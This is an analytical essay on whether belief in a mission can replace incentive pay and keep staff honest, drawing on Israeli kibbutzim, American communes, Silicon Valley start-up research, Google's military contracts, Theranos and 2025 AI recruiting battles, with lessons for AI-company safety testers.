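Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell studied this kind of misconduct in 2010 with two surveys of employees. They asked, for example, whether people would exaggerate the quality of their company's products or withhold bad news about them to help the company. Employees who identified strongly with the company were more willing to do so, but only if they also believed strongly in returning favours. Their answers may not match what they would actually do, and the surveys could not prove that identifying with the company made them more willing.

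A tester who wants AI to be safe has no reason to hide a flaw, but one who feels indebted to a company that has treated her well may want to spare it embarrassment. Concern for safety and loyalty to the company can also merge. An employee who thinks humanity's best hope is for her company to stay ahead of careless rivals can see a misleading report as a service to the mission. In that case, a culture that reduces expense fraud could make safety reports less reliable.

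### Larger stakes and longer work

The tasks in these experiments lasted between a few minutes and four hours, but enthusiasm for a cause could easily wear off over several years. The "Discover Your Purpose" trial ran for longer, but it did not measure honesty. Random assignment also limits what these experiments show about AI companies, because it isolates the effect of a mission on people who did not choose it, whereas an AI company mostly employs people who applied.

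Experiments with small stakes don't necessarily make people look more honest than they are. In *Monetary Incentives and the Contagion of Unethical Behavior*, Le Maux, Masclet and Necker (2021) showed each of 560 participants a number from one to six and paid them according to the number they reported. People lied less when the payoffs were very high. But even those payoffs were tiny compared with shares that could make an employee rich, and nobody has run a comparable experiment with sums that large.

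The larger difference is in the judgement required. Someone who sees a two and reports a six knows she is lying, as does a worker who falsely claims to have made a telephone call. But a tester who stops searching after eight days may sincerely believe she has done enough. She and her manager may also disagree about how dangerous a flaw is, and no participant in these experiments had to make that kind of assessment.

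Burbano and Chiles caught dishonest workers by knowing the right answer in advance. An AI company could do the same by planting a flaw in a model and checking whether its testers found and reported it. This would show how hard they search under ordinary conditions. To learn whether they would report a flaw that would stop a launch, the company would have to make them believe that a real launch depended on what they reported.

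## Kibbutzim and communes that ran on belief instead of pay

Israel's kibbutzim operated without incentive pay for most of a century. A kibbutz is a voluntary community whose members pool what they earn. Until the late 1990s, almost all kibbutzim shared this income equally, regardless of how well each member worked. Young immigrants from eastern Europe, mostly socialists, founded the first kibbutz in 1910, and by 1995 there were 268, with about 120,000 members.

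Abramitzky's *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018) examines how equal sharing survived for so long on kibbutzim when members had good reasons to slack or, if they were skilled, to leave for the city. In a review of the book, Braude (2019) remarked that the eventual decline of the kibbutzim may seem inevitable to many economists.

### How a kibbutz kept people working

Kibbutzim tried to raise children who believed in communal life. For decades, children lived together in their own houses, apart from their parents, and learned to value cooperation over competition. Adults who wanted to join had to live in the kibbutz for a year or two before the members voted on whether to admit them. But each generation was less ideological than the one before, largely because people born in a kibbutz had never chosen to live there.

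Members also had a practical reason to like equal sharing, because it protected them if they fell ill, lost their work or turned out not to be very good at it. *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) cites a late-1960s survey in which more than a thousand members ranked building a just society first and economic security second, ahead of promoting socialism and fellowship.

Peer pressure discouraged slacking. Members worked, ate and lived among the same people, and gossip spread quickly. A veteran of the first kibbutz recalled that "nobody said a word" to a man who shirked, but the atmosphere in the dining hall that evening was such that he left the next morning. Admired members could become leaders for a few years, which rewarded effort without money.

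Kibbutzim seem to have been better at getting members to work long hours than at getting them to work well. In all four Israeli censuses between 1961 and 1995, kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Jewish Israelis. But in a 2005 survey, after many kibbutzim had introduced unequal pay, members of those that still shared equally tended to report a weaker work ethic around them than members of the others did, even when the kibbutzim were similarly wealthy. A likely reason is that neighbours, like a tester's colleagues at an AI company, can easily see how long someone works but not how well.

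### What members lost by leaving

Kibbutzim were also hard to leave. Members did not own their homes and could not take a share of the common property with them. They had no private savings and nothing to inherit from their parents. For many years kibbutzim discouraged higher education, and when they first allowed it, they favoured subjects such as agronomy over law, which would have been more useful to someone who left.

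Abramitzky's model shows how common property can hold a community together. People join before they know how productive they will be. Later, half of them find that they could earn H outside, and the other half only L. They can leave at any time, but they forfeit the property they contributed. If this property adds K to what each member can consume, equal sharing keeps everyone only if

K ≥ (H − L)/2

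Suppose that H is 100 and L is 40. Members produce 70 on average, so common property has to add 30 per member before an equal share matches what the most productive could earn elsewhere. If it adds only 10, an equal share is 80 and the most productive members leave. To keep them, the kibbutz would have to give them 100 each, leaving 60 each for everyone else. If a boom raised H to 120, common property would have to add 40 per member to sustain equal sharing.

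The model doesn't include belief, but it is easy to add. If productive members would give up 10 to live by their principles, they would stay for 90 instead of 100, and the kibbutz would need only 20 in common property instead of 30 to keep them. Since belief and common property have the same effect on whether people stay, an outsider who sees skilled members turn down better pay can't tell which is keeping them there.

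### Who left

More than a fifth of kibbutz members left between 1983 and 1995, when kibbutzim still shared income equally. Abramitzky followed individuals from one census to the next and found that those with at least a high school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave. People in highly skilled occupations were over 8 points more likely to leave, and people in low-skilled occupations were over 9 points less likely. After moving to the city, those who left earned more than similar people who had always lived there.

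Equal pay may not be the only reason educated members left kibbutzim, since educated people leave villages for cities in many countries. But the gap in departure rates between skilled and unskilled people was larger in kibbutzim than in other rural parts of Israel, even though fewer people left kibbutzim overall. This pattern fits a community that was hard to leave but offered its most productive members too little.

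The effect of outside wages is harder to measure. Between 1966 and 2000, kibbutz membership tended to do worse when the Israeli economy was growing fast, but only weakly (a correlation of −0.22). The technology boom of the mid-1990s greatly increased what skilled members could earn elsewhere, and many kibbutzim gave up equal sharing soon afterwards. But they had also been through a debt crisis by then, so the boom does not fully explain the change.

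The census did not ask about ideology. It therefore cannot show whether the skilled members who stayed were the strongest believers.

### Wealth and ideology after the debt crisis

In the early 1980s, kibbutzim borrowed heavily to expand their factories and enlarge members' homes so that children could live with their parents. High inflation made the loans easy to repay until 1985, when the government's campaign against inflation raised interest rates and left many kibbutzim with huge debts. Each one's debt depended largely on when it had borrowed. Kibbutzim had guaranteed one another's debts until a new regulation ended this, and communities with similar living standards suddenly differed in wealth.

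This allowed Abramitzky to compare the effects of wealth and ideology on 184 kibbutzim. Some kept equal sharing, while others adopted anything from small pay differences to a "safety net" system, in which pay depended mostly on what each member earned. He measured ideology by whether a kibbutz belonged to the more socialist of the two main movements, how many members voted for socialist parties, and how far that vote had fallen over the previous 20 years. The first two rows of the table show how the probability of each outcome changed when wealth or ideology rose by one standard deviation.

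| | Wealth | Ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Kept full equal sharing | From 14% to 26% | From 12% to 19% |
| Adopted the safety net system | From 57% to 36% | From 58% to 44% |
| Variation in equality explained by this factor alone | 14% | 6% |

Wealth and ideology together explained 17 per cent of the variation, so most of the differences between kibbutzim had other causes or came from measurement error. Votes are a crude measure of belief in equality, which probably makes ideology look less important than it was. Even so, the evidence on wealth is stronger, because the crisis changed kibbutzim's wealth partly by luck and nothing comparable changed their ideology.

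In his 2007 abstract, Abramitzky concluded that ideology mattered less than economic forces. In the abstract of the published version (2008), he wrote only that ideology "facilitates" equality. Many religious kibbutzim kept equal sharing, but religious kibbutzim also escaped the financial crisis, so their example cannot settle whether ideology or economic forces mattered more.

Ideology had no visible effect on how many people left. When all the kibbutzim still shared equally, the wealthier ones lost fewer members, but those with more socialist voters did not. Abramitzky could not compare departures from the two kibbutz movements because they recorded them differently, but belief seems to have had more influence on which rules members would accept than on whether they stayed. If the same is true of an AI company, employees who believe in its mission might support a costly delay and still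 leave for a better offer.

Changing how people are paid may change what they believe. After kibbutzim moved away from equal sharing, their members voted more for centre and right parties and less for left ones, mainly in the less ideological kibbutz movement. An AI company that pays its staff in shares cannot assume that their beliefs will stay the same after it hires them.

### What lasting communes demanded

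Unlike the kibbutzim, American communes had no state behind them, and sociologists have studied what made their members committed. Kanter (1968), in *Commitment and Social Organization*, compared nineteenth-century communes that lasted with ones that soon broke up. She described commitment as a match between what people want to do and what they have to do. An employer whose staff all wanted to do what they had to do would have no agency costs. Kanter identified six processes that produce commitment.

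| Process | Example | What it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Giving up alcohol or sex | Willingness to stay |
| Investment | Signing over property | Willingness to stay |
| Renunciation | Limiting contact with outsiders | Attachment to the group |
| Communion | Working and worshipping together | Attachment to the group |
| Mortification | Confessing faults to other members | Obedience to the group's norms |
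| Surrender | Vowing to follow its teachings | Obedience to the group's norms |

Communes that lasted generally made more use of these practices. But investment locks members in, since someone who has signed over her farm may stay because she can't get it back. Many long-lived communes also consisted of immigrants who shared a religion and a language. *Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) points out that these communes may have lasted because their members were isolated in a new country, not because they were satisfied.

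Rubin and colleagues also report an objection by the anthropologist Jonathan Andelson that Kanter counted a commune as having a practice, such as celibacy, if it had followed it at any point in its history. Communes that lasted longer had more time to try each practice. Suppose that every commune has a 2 per cent chance each year of adopting some practice that does nothing for commitment. A commune that lasts 50 years has a 64 per cent chance of having tried it, compared with 10 per cent for one that lasts five. The practice would then appear to help communes survive even though it had no effect.

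### Costly requirements in religious and secular groups

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, studied the rules and rituals of 83 nineteenth-century American communes to test the theory that demanding requirements signal commitment. A person who wants to live off other people's work has little reason to join a commune if she must first give up alcohol, private property and contact with friends. Members who accept these demands can therefore trust one another more.

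Religious communes that demanded more of their members lasted longer, but greater demands made no clear difference among secular communes. A later study, *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018), compared 11 groups, including four American student fraternities that demand a lot from their members. It found that the demands of membership did not explain how much members trusted one another.

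One possible reason is that religious people expect their main reward after death, so a hard life in the commune does not prove they chose badly. Members of a secular commune expect their reward in this life and can compare the commune with the world outside. An AI company is closer to a secular commune in this respect. Its employees can easily find out what a rival pays, but they may not know for decades whether their work has made AI safer.

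Ritual may also matter more than sacrifice. Ruffle and Sosis (2007) ran field experiments in religious and secular kibbutzim and found that religious men cooperated more than religious women or secular members of either sex. The men who took part in collective rituals most often were the most cooperative. This could mean that ritual makes people cooperative or that cooperative people attend more rituals.

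In an earlier experiment, kibbutz members cooperated more than city residents when they knew that their anonymous partner also came from a kibbutz, but not when the partner came from the city. This suggests that employees of a company whose mission is to benefit humanity may become very loyal to one another without becoming any more considerate of outsiders.

### Whether sacrifice selects believers or creates them

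Kanter and the signalling theorists explain the link between sacrifice and commitment differently. Kanter thought that giving something up for a group makes people value it more, because otherwise the sacrifice would seem pointless. In the signalling theory, sacrifice keeps the half-hearted out and need not change anyone's mind.

Deterring non-believers and converting them can produce the same share of believers. Suppose that 100 people want to join a commune and half of them are believers. If a harsh entry requirement deters five believers and 40 others, believers make up 82 per cent of those who join, although nobody has changed their mind. If all 100 join and the hardship converts 32 of the others, the share is also 82 per cent. Anyone who studied only the members could not tell the two communes apart. A researcher would have to measure people's beliefs before they applied and again after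 they joined.

If sacrifice creates belief, a company could ask more of its current staff and expect them to become more committed. If sacrifice only selects people who already believe, the same demand would mostly make people leave, leaving a smaller but more committed staff.

Departures also distort the evidence because a visitor to an old kibbutz meets mainly those who stayed, and may conclude that communal life makes people devoted to it. This survivorship bias also affects comparisons between communities. The kibbutzim are famous because they lasted, while many communes whose members believed just as strongly soon collapsed. Looking only at the survivors would therefore overstate how often belief keeps a community going. Kanter reduced this problem by including communes that failed, although some that failed quickly may have left too few records to study.

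Rubin and colleagues instead surveyed 215 existing communities, mostly through one representative each. They found no link between the number of commitment practices a community used and satisfaction with how it made decisions. Communities in which members had an equal say scored 0.88 points higher on the ten-point satisfaction scale. That difference is not very surprising, because the scale asked about decision-making itself, including whether it was fair and involved everyone. Satisfaction is also different from commitment, and few of these communities used the strict practices that Kanter studied.

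### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

Peer pressure is much weaker in an AI company than it was in a kibbutz. A kibbutz member who disappointed her colleagues had to face them at dinner, and her children went to school with theirs, whereas an AI researcher can go home to people who know nothing about her work. Abramitzky found that a kibbutz's size made no difference to whether it kept equal sharing, but the largest kibbutzim had just over 1,000 members. Anthropic is more than twice as large as any of them, so the finding is weak evidence about whether its staff can still monitor one another.

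Leaving an AI company is also much easier than leaving a kibbutz, because a researcher keeps her skills and savings and can start at a competitor within days. If she has nothing to lose by leaving and still turns down a much better offer, that is stronger evidence of belief than a kibbutz member's decision to stay. But if she would forfeit shares, she may be staying to keep them, just as a kibbutz member may stay because of what he would lose by leaving.

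Wealth can also make it easier to leave once it belongs to the employee. A kibbutz's property kept members in because they could not take it with them. A researcher who fully owns her shares keeps them when she resigns, and the more they are worth, the less she needs the job.

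## Mission-driven companies before the AI boom

Silicon Valley start-ups resemble AI companies more closely than kibbutzim do, because an unhappy engineer could join another start-up without moving house. In the mid-1990s, Stanford sociologists began following a sample of these firms to find out whether a founder's ideas about managing people affected a firm's chances of success.

### Five ways to run a start-up

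The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies covered firms in computing, telecommunications, semiconductors and medical technology. All had at least ten employees, and most were no more than ten years old. Interviewers asked founders whether they had started out with a "model or blueprint" for the organisation. The interviewers sorted the answers by what founders expected would keep employees at the firm, whom they wanted to hire, and how they planned to control the work. These choices allow 36 combinations, but more than half of the founders had one of the same five in mind. The table uses the counts for 156 firms that Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) gave in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*.

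| Model | What holds employees | Whom to hire | What controls the work | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | People who fit the culture | Colleagues and culture | 11 |
| Star | Challenging work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 |
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with the skills needed now | Colleagues and culture | 49 |
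| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with the skills needed now | Formal procedures | 8 |
| Autocracy | Money | People with the skills needed now | The boss's direct oversight | 5 |

The commitment model is close to Ouchi's clan. Founders who used it wanted a family feeling strong enough to keep key engineers from leaving. Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) called this attachment "love" in *Labor Pains*. The star model borrows from academic science the practice of hiring the most promising people and leaving them alone. Under the engineering model, the Valley's default, employees were loyal to a project rather than to the company. An AI company that holds culture interviews and also competes for the world's best researchers combines the commitment and star models.

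However, none of the models includes a mission. The project tested attachment to an employer, which people can feel even toward a company that makes network switches, so its evidence on belief in a cause is indirect.

### Survival, flotation and growth

Hannan and colleagues tracked the firms until June 2001. They counted a firm as a failure if it closed, disappeared without a trace or sold itself while in obvious distress. The table compares each model with the engineering model, after adjusting for industry, revenue, venture capital and market conditions.

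| Founder's model | Rate of failure | Rate of flotation | Monthly growth in market value after flotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | No failures | 3.2 times | 2% lower* |
| Star | 0.3 times* | 0.8 times* | 6% higher |
| Bureaucracy | 0.6 times* | 1.5 times* | 1% lower* |
| Autocracy | 2.3 times* | 1.3 times* | 5% lower |

*An asterisk marks a difference from engineering that is not significant at the 5 per cent level.*

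None of the commitment firms failed, and they went public sooner, but investors who bought shares afterwards did better with star firms. The survival record is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only 11 firms. About 18 per cent of all the firms failed, and if each commitment firm had run that average risk, there would have been roughly a one in nine chance that none of them failed. The growth figures come from only 42 firms that went public during the study.

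The project's most direct evidence on agency cost comes from counting managers. *Building the iron cage* (Baron, 1999) reported that firms with bureaucratic founders later built up more management and administration than similar firms, especially those with commitment founders. If employees who are attached to their firm need less supervision, a commitment firm saves on monitoring. But bad work may also go unnoticed in a firm with few managers.

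In *Walking the Talk*, Burton and O'Reilly (2004) separated what leaders said they valued from how their firms treated staff. Commitment values and commitment practices were both associated with a higher chance of going public and a lower chance of failure, and each strengthened the effect of the other. Burton and O'Reilly attribute this to employees judging a practice by the motive they see behind it. Staff may see stock options as generosity or as an attempt to stop them leaving, and work differently as a result. AI companies hand out far larger grants, so they have more to gain if staff see the grants as generous.

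### What happened when the model changed

By the time of the interviews, about half of the firms had moved away from the founder's model, and they later failed at about three times the rate of the others. Hiring an outside chief executive without changing the model made no clear difference. Among firms that went public, those that had changed models grew in market value 5 per cent a month more slowly, which compounds to a nearly sixfold gap after three years.

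The gap was smaller, at 3 per cent a month, when an outsider had also taken over as chief executive. Hannan and colleagues suggest that employees feel more betrayed when the people who made a promise break it. On that reasoning, the founders of an AI company would do more damage by abandoning its mission than a successor would.

Baron and colleagues also found that changing a firm's employment model raised staff turnover, apparently most among the longest-serving employees, and that higher turnover was associated with slower revenue growth later. Giving up a commitment or star model seemed especially disruptive. Yet firms that kept a commitment model throughout did not retain staff significantly better than firms that had always been bureaucratic. Engineers may have disliked rules less than they disliked the company changing after they joined.

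None of this proves that the model caused the results. Founders chose their own models, and a founder with a good product and patient investors can more easily treat staff like family. The typical firm was six years old at the first visit, so founders were describing their original intentions from memory. The sample also left out firms that shut down before they had ten employees.

Another weakness in the evidence on changing models is that a struggling firm may change its model and then fail because of the problems it already had. Hannan and colleagues reply that investors would have noticed such problems when the firm went public, and that firms that had changed their model were worth no less than others on their first day of trading. That evidence covers only firms healthy enough to go public. In a summary of the research for Stanford, Rigoglioso (2007) reports that some firms tightened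 control under pressure from investors during a financial crunch, when they would have been more likely to fail anyway. Hannan also told her that commitment and star models come under strain as a firm grows. An AI company that multiplies its staff in a few years may therefore have to choose between keeping a model that no longer works and making a dangerous change.

### Purpose in large companies

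Companies that apply for *Fortune*'s list of best employers have to let a sample of their staff fill in a survey. *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019) used 456,666 responses to this survey, from 429 publicly traded American companies between 2006 and 2011. It measured purpose by how far employees agreed with four statements, including that their work was "not just a job" and that they felt proud of what the company accomplished.

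Purpose measured in this way had no clear link to profit or market value. Gartenberg and colleagues then looked at which other answers tended to accompany it. At some companies, employees who felt a sense of purpose also described their workplace as fun and their colleagues as a family, but these companies performed no better than others. At other companies, employees with a sense of purpose said managers knew where the company was going, made expectations clear and supplied what people needed to do their jobs. Moving from the bottom tenth to the top tenth of companies on this combination of purpose and clarity was associated with a return on assets 3.8 percentage points higher; the sample average was 10 per cent.

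A sense of purpose resembles shared values, and clarity resembles a shared belief about how to achieve them, so the result fits Van den Steen's argument that a company needs both. It fits less well with the Stanford project, since commitment founders wanted their companies to feel like families. Size may explain the difference. Companies in the survey had 15,000 employees on average, and friendship probably coordinates 30 people better than it does thousands.

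Only the answers of middle managers and salaried professionals predicted company performance. Those of sales staff, hourly workers and executives did not, although executives reported the strongest sense of purpose. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that this is because a company can tie executives' pay to its results and measure much of what hourly workers do, but cannot easily write a contract for carrying out a strategy faithfully or passing information up to senior managers. A safety tester is a professional whose work is also hard to specify in a contract, so her sense of purpose should matter more to performance than the chief executive's.

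Success could also make employees feel that their work has a purpose. Gartenberg and colleagues doubt this, because success should please executives and sales staff most, since their pay depends on it. Shares in the companies with the most purpose and clarity also went on to earn 6.9 per cent a year more than their risk would predict, although six years of data are too few to estimate that figure precisely. But the link with return on assets disappeared for companies as a whole once the comparison allowed for the previous year's return, and remained only for professionals. The companies had also chosen to compete for a place on the list. The researchers describe their finding as an association rather than a cause.

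In a follow-up study described in ProMarket (2021), Gartenberg and Serafeim found less purpose with clarity in public companies and those owned by private equity firms. In public companies, but not private ones, it was also weaker among lower-ranking employees. They attributed this partly to owners who were less committed to the company. If going public itself has this effect, it should appear among Anthropic's engineers before its executives.

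### Google and Project Maven

In a letter to investors before Google went public in 2004, its founders promised "Don't be evil" and said that a company that did good things for the world would serve shareholders better in the long run, even if it gave up some short-term gains. Google's code of conduct told staff to speak up if they saw something they thought was wrong.

In 2018, Google employees learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. More than 4,000 of them told the company in a signed letter that it should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms, but said it would continue to help the armed forces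 in areas such as cybersecurity.

The protest succeeded partly because giving in cost Google little. The contract was reportedly worth about $15 million at first, though some managers hoped for far more later. If replacing an engineer costs $500,000, replacing 30 would have cost as much as that first $15 million. AI researchers were scarce, and rivals were keen to hire them. Google's leaders had also spent years telling staff that the company was different, so the protesters could cite those statements in their argument.

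In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from shutting the service down or denying it to particular parts of the government. Google had therefore agreed in advance not to make the kind of concession it had made over Maven. If Google's share was half, and replacing each engineer cost the same as assumed for Maven, 1,200 engineers would have had to leave to offset its revenue from the contract.

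Protest also became riskier for employees. Google cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, which reminded staff that they could be replaced. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Nimbus at two of its offices. The company said they had disrupted its work, while the protest group said some had only been bystanders. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that "this is a business" and not a place to fight over disruptive issues.

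In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. A sincere believer in Google's mission could accept that argument, and the protesters and executives may all have wanted AI to do good but disagreed about whether arming a democracy does. Without the pledge, though, staff no longer had a written promise on weapons and surveillance to hold their leaders to.

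### Google's Pentagon contract in 2026

In April 2026 more than 600 employees petitioned Pichai against a new Pentagon contract, and Google signed it anyway. The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose". It also provides that the models should not serve domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC interviews with Google staff. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the US government named eight companies with such agreements. Google's leaders could reasonably think the Pentagon would get AI whatever they decided.

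Nearly 5 per cent of the workforce at Google's parent company signed the Maven letter, compared with about 0.3 per cent for the 2026 petition. The drop does not show that belief fell by the same proportion, because people who fear for their jobs may not sign petitions. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, told the BBC that colleagues were afraid of retaliation and felt watched. Google replied that it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

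Liguori had tried those channels. She worked on making electricity grids more efficient, which she came to describe as "building the nice face of the devil". She told Breese that a senior manager refused to let her team discuss Nimbus in a meeting, and that the company deleted articles she had posted internally if they contained the word "genocide". According to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using up her sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October.

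A Google director left in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass, as Collins (2026) reported in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. The safety researcher Alex Turner drafted a set of limits for government contracts and lobbied Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner writes that nobody evaluated the limits before Google signed.

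Each departure leaves fewer employees to object to the next contract. Google may be partway through the staff turnover that Besley and Ghatak expected after a change of mission. If so, its workforce will become easier to manage and less likely to restrain the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have also had protests and resignations.

Staff pressure did win a concession from Google in 2026. Liguori had signed an agreement with a clause that barred her from criticising the company for life, and she broke it. In November a Google executive told staff in Britain that the company would not enforce that clause against people who criticised it after leaving. The concession cost Google no revenue, which makes it more like Maven than Nimbus.

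### Theranos and the duty to believe

Unlike Google's employees, those at Theranos, the blood-testing company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, had reason to doubt that their company's technology worked. Holmes said that its machines could run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, so that people could catch diseases early and lose fewer loved ones too soon. By 2014 investors valued the company at about $9 billion. But its own device, the Edison, could run only about a dozen kinds of test, and its results were unreliable. Theranos did most of its testing on other manufacturers' machines.

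According to John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed Theranos, Elizabeth Holmes told staff that she was building a religion and that anyone who did not believe should leave. Her deputy and partner, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, demanded complete devotion in cruder terms. Under these demands, an employee's report that a test gave the wrong answer became a sign of disloyalty rather than evidence of a fault.

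Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung joined in 2013, soon after leaving university, and both were enthusiastic about the mission. Cheung worked in the laboratory, where staff checked the Edison by testing samples with known results. It often failed, and she saw colleagues throw out inconvenient readings until it passed. Shultz found that it could give very different results for the same blood. He also learned that when the laboratory had to prove its accuracy to regulators, it reported results from conventional machines instead of the Edison's.

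Shultz wrote to New York State's health department under a false name to ask about this practice, and an official replied that it sounded like cheating. In April 2014 he emailed his concerns to Holmes. Balwani replied, dismissing Shultz's competence, and Shultz resigned. Cheung took her own concerns to Balwani, got a similar response and also left. Shultz's grandfather George, a former US secretary of state, sat on the Theranos board. The two young employees tried to convince him, but he trusted Holmes.

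Secrecy at Theranos had made it easy for others to go on believing. The company discouraged its teams from discussing their work with one another, so an employee who saw a failure could assume that another team had solved the problem. An employee who believed in the mission could also explain the secrecy innocently, since a small company with a world-changing invention would naturally hide it from large competitors. Theories of groupthink give other reasons why colleagues stay quiet.

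Once people stopped believing in it, Theranos relied on lawyers. In 2015, when the company suspected that Shultz was talking to Carreyrou, two of its lawyers confronted him at his grandfather's house and pressed him to sign a statement. He refused, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his defence. Outside her new workplace, a stranger handed Cheung a letter threatening to sue her. Almost nobody knew the address on the letter, so she concluded that someone was following her.

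In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories. Its inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate danger, and Theranos later voided two years of Edison results. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

The mission seems to have given colleagues a reason to excuse bad results, but also to have given Cheung and Shultz a reason to care that patients might act on them. Unlike those colleagues, the two stayed loyal to the patients when this conflicted with loyalty to Holmes. They also had unusual help. Few junior employees have parents who can find $400,000, and people who saw the same failures but could not afford to speak are mostly absent from the story.

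### Who could check the leaders' claims

Many employees at both Google and Theranos believed in their company's mission, so belief alone does not explain why staff corrected Google's leaders in 2018 but failed to correct Elizabeth Holmes for years. How much employees were able to find out explains more of the difference.

| Case | What the leaders claimed | Who could check | What stood in the way |
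|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | The work on Maven was consistent with the company's values | Thousands of employees | Little, once they knew of the contract |
| Google, 2026 | Its contract and principles keep military use responsible | Mainly the Pentagon | Classified networks |
| Theranos | The device gave accurate results | A few laboratory staff, and inspectors | Secrecy between teams, false reporting and legal threats |

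In 2018, Google employees could discuss Maven on internal forums and compare it with a promise they all knew. In 2026, even a determined employee could not see how the Pentagon was using the company's models, so however strongly staff believed in Google's principles, they could not tell whether the Pentagon was keeping to them. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC that the company seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses of its AI and little knowledge of them.

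At Theranos, the people who could check whether the tests worked were few, junior and easy to threaten. Cheung's complaint worked because an outside agency already had the power to inspect the lab, and because blood test results can be checked. Inspectors could see whether the Edison gave the right result for a known sample, without having to judge whether Cheung or Holmes was more sincere.

A tester at an AI company is in a position much like Cheung's, since she may be one of a few people who have seen a model misbehave. Outsiders can try to reproduce her findings if they have the model, but before a release they usually depend on the company for access. Even with access, they have no reference sample for judging how much misbehaviour is too much. The company's leaders also make the larger claim that humanity is better off if their company stays ahead. Nobody can check that claim for years,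 so a manager can use it to answer almost any result she brings.

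## Rival offers and share wealth as tests of belief

If belief in a mission keeps people at a company, they should turn down offers that would tempt someone who works only for money. In the summer of 2025, Meta made such offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple.

### Meta's offers and two replies

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often personally approached candidates for a new "superintelligence" laboratory, according to OODA Loop. Burleigh (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg’s $100 million…*, reports signing bonuses of $100 million and at least seven recruits from OpenAI. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few senior people had offers that large, and that these were not simply signing bonuses.

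OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his researchers that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", in a message that *Wired* published that July. He predicted that Meta's approach would cause deep cultural problems. But he also appealed to the researchers' financial interests, writing that OpenAI's shares had far more room to rise than Meta's and that the company was reviewing its researchers' pay.

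OpenAI did pay to keep people. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that OpenAI gave staff more stock than its competitors did, let new employees' options vest sooner, and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. Even before Meta's campaign, OpenAI had reportedly offered some researchers bonuses of over $2 million and at least $20 million in extra equity to keep them from joining a start-up founded by its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

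Amodei refused to match Meta's offers. Anthropic assigns each recruit to a pay level, and he thought it unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg happened to pick them. He said that many of his staff had turned Meta down, and that some "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". He thought Meta was trying to buy alignment with a mission, and that this could not be bought.

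His policy also has an economic rationale. If a company matches outside offers, employees who go looking for them get a raise while a believer who ignores Zuckerberg's messages gets nothing, so staff soon learn to collect offers. Amodei was betting that the mission would make up for the lower pay, as in Besley and Ghatak's model, even when the difference was very large.

By his account the bet paid off, but it is hard to tell how much belief contributed. Outsiders don't know how many people at each company received an offer, and seven departures from OpenAI would suggest weaker belief if Meta had approached ten people than if it had approached a hundred. Refusing $100 million also doesn't prove that the mission is worth $100 million to someone. A researcher who expects to have $50 million anyway may see little use for more, or may stay because she likes her colleagues.

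### What the retention figures measure

The most widely quoted figures on staff loyalty come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm. The table gives the retention rates it found and the flow of engineers between Anthropic and two rivals, as reported in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025).

| Company | Recruits still there after two years | Engineers moving to Anthropic for each one moving the other way |
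|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | – |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | Almost 11 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 8 |
| Meta | 64% | Not reported |

SignalFire counted how many of the people each company hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Gülen (2025) adds in *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs?* that SignalFire tracks careers through LinkedIn, so it can miss people who have no profile or are slow to update it.

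These figures don't measure how anyone responded to Meta's offers, though Burleigh cited them as a sign that Anthropic's staff were resisting Meta. The two-year periods had ended by early 2025, and SignalFire published its report in May, before news of the offers broke in June.

The two-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is also too small to mean much. If Anthropic had hired 150 people in the period, chance could easily have moved its figure six points either way. DeepMind also reportedly holds some researchers to non-compete clauses of six to twelve months, which would discourage them from leaving regardless of what they believed. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is too large to attribute to chance alone.

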